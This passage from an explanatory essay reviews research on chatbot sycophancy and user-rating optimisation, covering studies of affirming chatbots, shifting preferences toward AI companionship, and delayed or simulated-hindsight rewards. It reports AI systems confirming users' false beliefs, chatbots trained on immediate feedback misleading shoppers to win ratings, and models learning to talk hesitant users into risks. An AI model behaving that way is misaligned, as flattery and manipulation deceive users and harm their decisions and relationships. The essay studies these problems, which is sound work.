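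The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of risk, from none to severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm that the government is plotting against the user, or rule on all of the user's moral questions. For actions, users typically asked Claude to write one romantic message after another and sent them word for word. The researchers call the risk they measured disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

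Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

To see what users thought, the researchers turned to more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-ups with the average for all rated conversations:

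| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments not the user's own | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later came back to say "it wasn't me". The brother might feel the same about his toast after reading it to people who know him. Someone who has adopted a false belief has no similar moment to prompt regret. Most of these users expressed none, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

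The low ratings are partly a result of the method. The researchers often relied on the user's regret to recognise that a harmful action or judgment had happened, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly.

The high ratings have a different problem, which is that users rated whole conversations and never saw how else Claude might have replied. Someone who asked for a verdict on a former partner might have given a balanced answer a thumbs-up too. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so more generous ratings for relationship advice than for code can't alone explain it. Still, the data show only that approval and risk occur together.

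They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Choosing the answers the reward model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. The reward model therefore didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it didn't counteract it either.

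### When use changes what people want

Using a chatbot can also change how people feel about talking to other people. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. The researchers instructed GPT-4o either to affirm whatever the user thought or to stay neutral, and in two studies they added a version that challenged the user.

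The first two studies found that people look mainly to friends and family for understanding and reassurance. The affirming version provided more of both than the neutral one, but people rated its practical advice no higher. In the third study, people who had just talked to the affirming version expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand the same problem, and felt less need to talk about it further.

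The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about unwise things they had done or were considering, such as neglecting their sleep. People with the affirming version were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and felt about as well understood by them. The researchers' explanation is that the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, which made those people seem less special. The difference is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs repeating.

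In the last study, 500 people tried all three unlabeled versions and chose one to continue with. The affirming version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured how quickly such preferences change. In two experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared even among people who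 had initially preferred a human.

The groups' starting points suggest that five minutes with an AI did little to change people's choice. About 68% of the AI group had already chosen an AI before the conversation, and that share rose by only two or three points. In the human group, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups came from people who talked to a stranger and found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared.

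A longer study with OpenAI gives clearer evidence that AI use itself changes preferences. Over 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned to personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). Among those assigned to non-personal topics, neither share changed much. However, 2,539 people had originally enrolled, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. The study also relied on people's stated preferences and didn't check whom they actually turned to.

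### Asking again later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should reward delayed outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. The main technical obstacle is credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier outputs caused a later result. A month after asking for career advice, a user may have had 50 more conversations and got a new manager, either of which could also have affected the outcome.

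Suppose better advice raises the share of people who are content with their decision a month later from 50% to 52%. A developer would need about 10,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for comparing two versions of a popular chatbot, but one person's answer is very weak evidence of how good a single reply was. Delayed questions are therefore better suited to deciding which version to release than to rewarding individual outputs.

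Waiting also helps only if something changes the person's mind in the meantime. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the novelty of a warm chatbot wore off. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the affirming version as more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. Someone who gets help with a wedding toast will see at the wedding how well it works, but a user who believes his colleagues are plotting against him may never encounter anything that tests that belief, and he could be just as grateful for the confirmation a year later.

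### Showing the outcome before asking

A trainer can avoid the wait by simulating what would happen next. This method comes from Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shoppers bought televisions without the resolution they wanted. A rating given straight after a conversation depends on how the user expects things to turn out, and the chatbot can inflate that expectation. In their method, a separate model predicts the outcome of the user's decision without relying on what the chatbot said. The user, or a model playing the user, gives a rating after seeing that outcome. Lying about the television no longer raises the rating, because the rater sees that it arrived with the wrong resolution.

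In another test, 200 real people used the trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked the chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep it or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (of 5) | Second rating | Value of the decision | Regret rate |
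|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it. An A/B test on the first ratings would have shown the chatbots about equal, with the one that misled people slightly ahead.

A shop is easy to simulate because the answer is in a table of product features. For the toast, the simulator would have to predict how the groom's grandmother will react to a joke. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for lying, because nothing the chatbot says will change the simulated outcome. But the chatbot still influences which option the user picks. If the simulator is too optimistic about how people fare after quitting their jobs, the chatbot can raise its reward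 by persuading more users to quit. The researchers accept that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more adaptable simulations.

### Rewarding what lasts and who returns

Cursor's measure of lasting edits works fairly well because programmers can test the code by running it. Personal advice can't be tested this way, so rewarding persistence would count some bad outcomes as successes. For example, a message to a former partner stays sent even if the sender regrets it, and a false belief can last for decades.

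Retention, or whether people come back, is easier to record. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on Pinterest recommendations, defines it as a reward of 1 if the user returns and is active within a set time, and 0 otherwise. The system then optimises proxies for this reward that are based on what users do after seeing a recommendation.

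The two-selves model offers some support for rewarding retention. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so a user who returns must expect some benefit, or at least no loss. But in the earlier example, the user who gains 1 from a session returns just as reliably as the one who gains 5, so retention would rule out only the last row of that table. The argument also fails if the impulsive self opens the app, perhaps after a notification.

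The warm chatbots are a harder case because people became more inclined to seek AI companionship but did not find the warm versions more helpful or end the month in better health. Rewarding retention would treat that desire as a benefit. It would also undervalue help that solves a problem for good, since the brother has no reason to return once the wedding is over. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the person.

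To check whether people return to a product because it helps them, a developer could ask a random group of users to stop using it for a few weeks. If it does help them, those who stop should end up worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite such experiments on social media, in which people who gave it up seemed no less happy and some seemed happier.

### Whose judgment should count

All of these remedies let a later judgment overrule a present wish, and critics can fairly call that paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but they adopt this as a point of view without trying to prove it. A man who wants sympathy on the night of a break-up isn't making a mistake just because he would rate candour higher a month later. Later judgments can also be flawed, because people blame sound advice that happened to turn out badly and credit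 reckless advice that happened to work. From the other side of the debate, *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI that replaces the user's values with its own, "however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them".

Anderson and colleagues try to meet the objection by making the long-term mode optional. Users would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to justify its disagreement briefly, and the user could always overrule it. This answers most of the charge of paternalism, since users would have chosen to be challenged.

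An optional coach mode does less for people who never switch it on. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a choice of styles will be enough, because most of their participants preferred the affirming version even after trying the others. But those participants chose while discussing a problem, after three short exchanges with each unlabelled version. People might choose differently if they read a description of the coach when calm, but none of these studies tested that.

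Respecting people's present wishes raises a different problem when the system has helped to form those wishes. Suppose a woman usually takes her worries to her sister, but after a month of talking to a chatbot, she prefers the chatbot. The month was a success by her new preference, but it moved her away from what she originally wanted. If the developer counts only the new preference, the chatbot is rewarded for changing her, regardless of how the change affects her life. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to change users' preferences in this way, talking hesitant users into taking risks.

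Her old preference can't be the only standard either, because people learn from experience. She may have discovered that the chatbot is patient and available at three in the morning, and a developer who held her to her earlier opinion would deny her the right to change her mind. Some of the change that Shi and colleagues measured looks like this kind of learning, since people found the AI more supportive than they had expected. The warm chatbots are harder to defend this way, because people's interest in AI companionship increased while their enjoyment and their sense of being understood declined. To tell whether a preference changed through learning, a developer needs measures other than preference, such as loneliness or how well the woman gets along with her sister. The developer also needs a comparison group whose preferences the chatbot has had little chance to change, like the people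 who spent 28 days discussing impersonal topics.
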